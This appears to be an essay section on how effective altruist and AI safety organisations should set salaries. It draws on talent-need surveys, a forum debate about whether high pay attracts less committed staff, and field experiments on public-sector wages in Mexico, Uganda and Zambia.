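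Even if the answers were accurate, small differences between candidates could produce large differences in value. 80,000 Hours gives a hypothetical case in which each hire takes up $100,000 of a manager's time a year. Candidate A produces $150,000 of work, B $110,000 and C $100,000. After subtracting the manager's time, the net value is $50,000 for A, $10,000 for B and zero for C. A produces 36 percent more than B but has five times the net value.

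A later survey separated the value of filling a post from the value of getting the best candidate. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* had 25 respondents at another meeting of effective altruist leaders. On average, they valued filling a junior post at $272,222 and a senior one at $1.45 million. They valued hiring their first choice instead of their second at $88,737 for a junior post and $455,278 for a senior one.

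These averages are far below the 2018 means of $1.05 million and $7.4 million, but Rethink Priorities notes that the earlier question was about losing an existing employee who then could not work for anyone for three years. The drop is therefore not evidence that staff had become less valuable. Respondents also found the new questions difficult, and their answers typically varied by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

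The gap between the first and second choice is the most useful of these figures for setting pay. If a junior employee stays for three years, a gap of $88,737 would justify paying the first choice up to about $30,000 a year more than the second. This assumes the extra money secures the first choice and the organisation doesn't have to give everyone else the same rise.

### The dispute over high salaries

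If good staff are worth so much more than they cost, it seems obvious to pay more to attract them. Some people in effective altruism resist this because they expect high salaries to attract less committed people. One manager surveyed in 2017 thought raising pay was unlikely to help much because the most suitable candidates were also the most altruistic.

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum argued in more detail that a higher salary attracts more applicants, but that the additional ones care more about money, so the average recruit is less committed. In a small organisation, a less committed researcher may choose interesting questions over important ones. A less committed operations manager may hire similar people, and the organisation slowly drifts from its purpose. The contributor described a team of ten that had lost much of its effectiveness because of two such colleagues.

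The contributor had no objection to $80,000 salaries but worried about salaries above $150,000, or above 120 percent of the market rate, becoming normal. The contributor proposed limiting pay to 80 percent of the market rate, with a lower percentage for higher salaries. Someone who could earn $200,000 elsewhere might receive 60 percent of that, or $120,000, compared with $140,000 under Lightcone's policy.

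The argument depends on whether people who accept low pay will also make good decisions about research. Critics replied that generosity and concern for effectiveness are different traits. In a study of the general population, psychologists found a correlation of about 0.24 between willingness to give resources to others and willingness to choose the most effective ways of helping, so generosity accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in concern for effectiveness.

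Even that result is uncertain. Another commenter noted that the psychologists had built their measures partly by choosing questions that predicted interest in effective altruism, which could have made the correlation too high or too low. Giving resources away also differs from accepting a low salary. The study is a good reason to doubt that low pay identifies the right people, but it doesn't show that pay has no effect on who applies.

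Low pay favours people whose other offers are poor, as well as those who can afford it. Experienced staff usually have more to lose, because they could earn more elsewhere and are more likely to have dependants. The review of AI safety hiring describes a shortage of senior operations staff who are both experienced and committed. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, the available candidates seem to be mostly committed juniors and uncommitted seniors, though the evidence is anecdotal. Higher pay would help if committed seniors exist but cannot afford to apply. If they don't exist, it would attract more uncommitted ones.

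### Three field experiments

Economists have randomly varied job advertisements to test how a job's terms affect who applies. Three of the best-known experiments involved public-service jobs in Mexico, Uganda and Zambia.

Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied a Mexican government programme that was hiring about 350 people to work in poor municipalities. The programme recruited at 106 sites, advertising 5,000 pesos a month at some, chosen at random, and 3,750 at the others. The higher wage attracted applicants who scored better on intelligence tests, had earned more in their previous jobs, and were at least as motivated to work in public service. People were also more likely to accept a job at the higher wage. The experiment did not measure how well the recruits did the work.

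The result in Uganda was less favourable to high pay. Deserranno (2019, *Financial Incentives as Signals*) worked with the nonprofit BRAC as it recruited health promoters, who give advice and sell health products in their villages. The job was new, so nobody knew what it would pay. Depending on their village, candidates heard about the low, middle or high part of the same range of likely earnings. The higher figures attracted more applicants and made posts easier to fill, but they put off people with strong social motivation, who took high pay as a sign that the job did less for the community. When hired, these people stayed longer and performed better.

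Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) varied career prospects, not pay, in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* When Zambia's government recruited community health workers across 48 districts, its advertisements emphasised careers in half of the districts and service to the community in the other half. The career advertisements attracted applicants who were less socially motivated on average, but there was no such difference among the most able applicants, who were the ones the government hired. Recruits from the career districts made 29 percent more household visits than the other recruits, and child malnutrition in the areas they served fell by 25 percent.

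The Ugandan and Zambian results suggest that, before raising pay, an institute should consider how much applicants already know about the job and how well it selects among them. High pay misled people in Uganda because they had little else to go on. Someone applying to MIRI has often read its work for years, but applicants to a new and unknown institute are closer to the Ugandan case. In Zambia, a less committed pool did no harm because the weaker applicants were not hired. AI safety employers are also highly selective, but choosing for ability will protect them only if their ablest applicants are also committed.

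These jobs are a poor comparison for specialist research. A supervisor can count household visits, so a health worker who stops caring will probably be noticed. A researcher who stops caring about existential risk may publish as many papers as before, but on less useful questions. Critics of high salaries mostly worry about that kind of failure, which none of the experiments could have detected. The wages were also very low by the standards of AI research. The two Mexican offers were worth roughly $300 and $400 a month, and an extra $100 may matter far more to someone earning that little than a rise from $150,000 to $200,000 does to an engineer. The experiments also tested who takes a job, not whether a pay rise changes the attitude of people who already have one.

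In the Mexican experiment, the researchers estimated that a 1 percent increase in the wage raised the number of people willing to take the job by about 2 percent, an elasticity of 2. In the debate over effective altruism salaries, a participant with experience of hiring at 80,000 Hours guessed that doubling pay would enlarge the hiring pool by only about 10 percent, an elasticity of roughly 0.1.

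The difference has a large effect on the marginal cost of a person-year. If an organisation pays everyone the same, hiring one more person means raising the pay of all the existing staff as well. Where *w* is the salary and *e* is the elasticity:

marginal salary cost of one more person-year = *w* × (1 + 1 ÷ *e*)

At a salary of $100,000, the next person-year costs about $150,000 if the elasticity is 2 and $1.1 million if it is 0.1. In the participant's own example, ten people earn $100,000 each and produce $1 million of value each. Doubling their pay to attract an eleventh raises the pay bill from $1 million to $2.2 million, so the organisation spends an extra $1.2 million to gain $1 million of value. If a 20 percent rise were enough, the extra cost would be $320,000 and the rise would be well worth paying.

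An organisation can avoid much of this cost by offering more only to the new recruit. But when 80,000 Hours asked managers in 2017 how they might spend more to attract staff, about a third worried that paying a newcomer more would force them to raise everyone else's salary.
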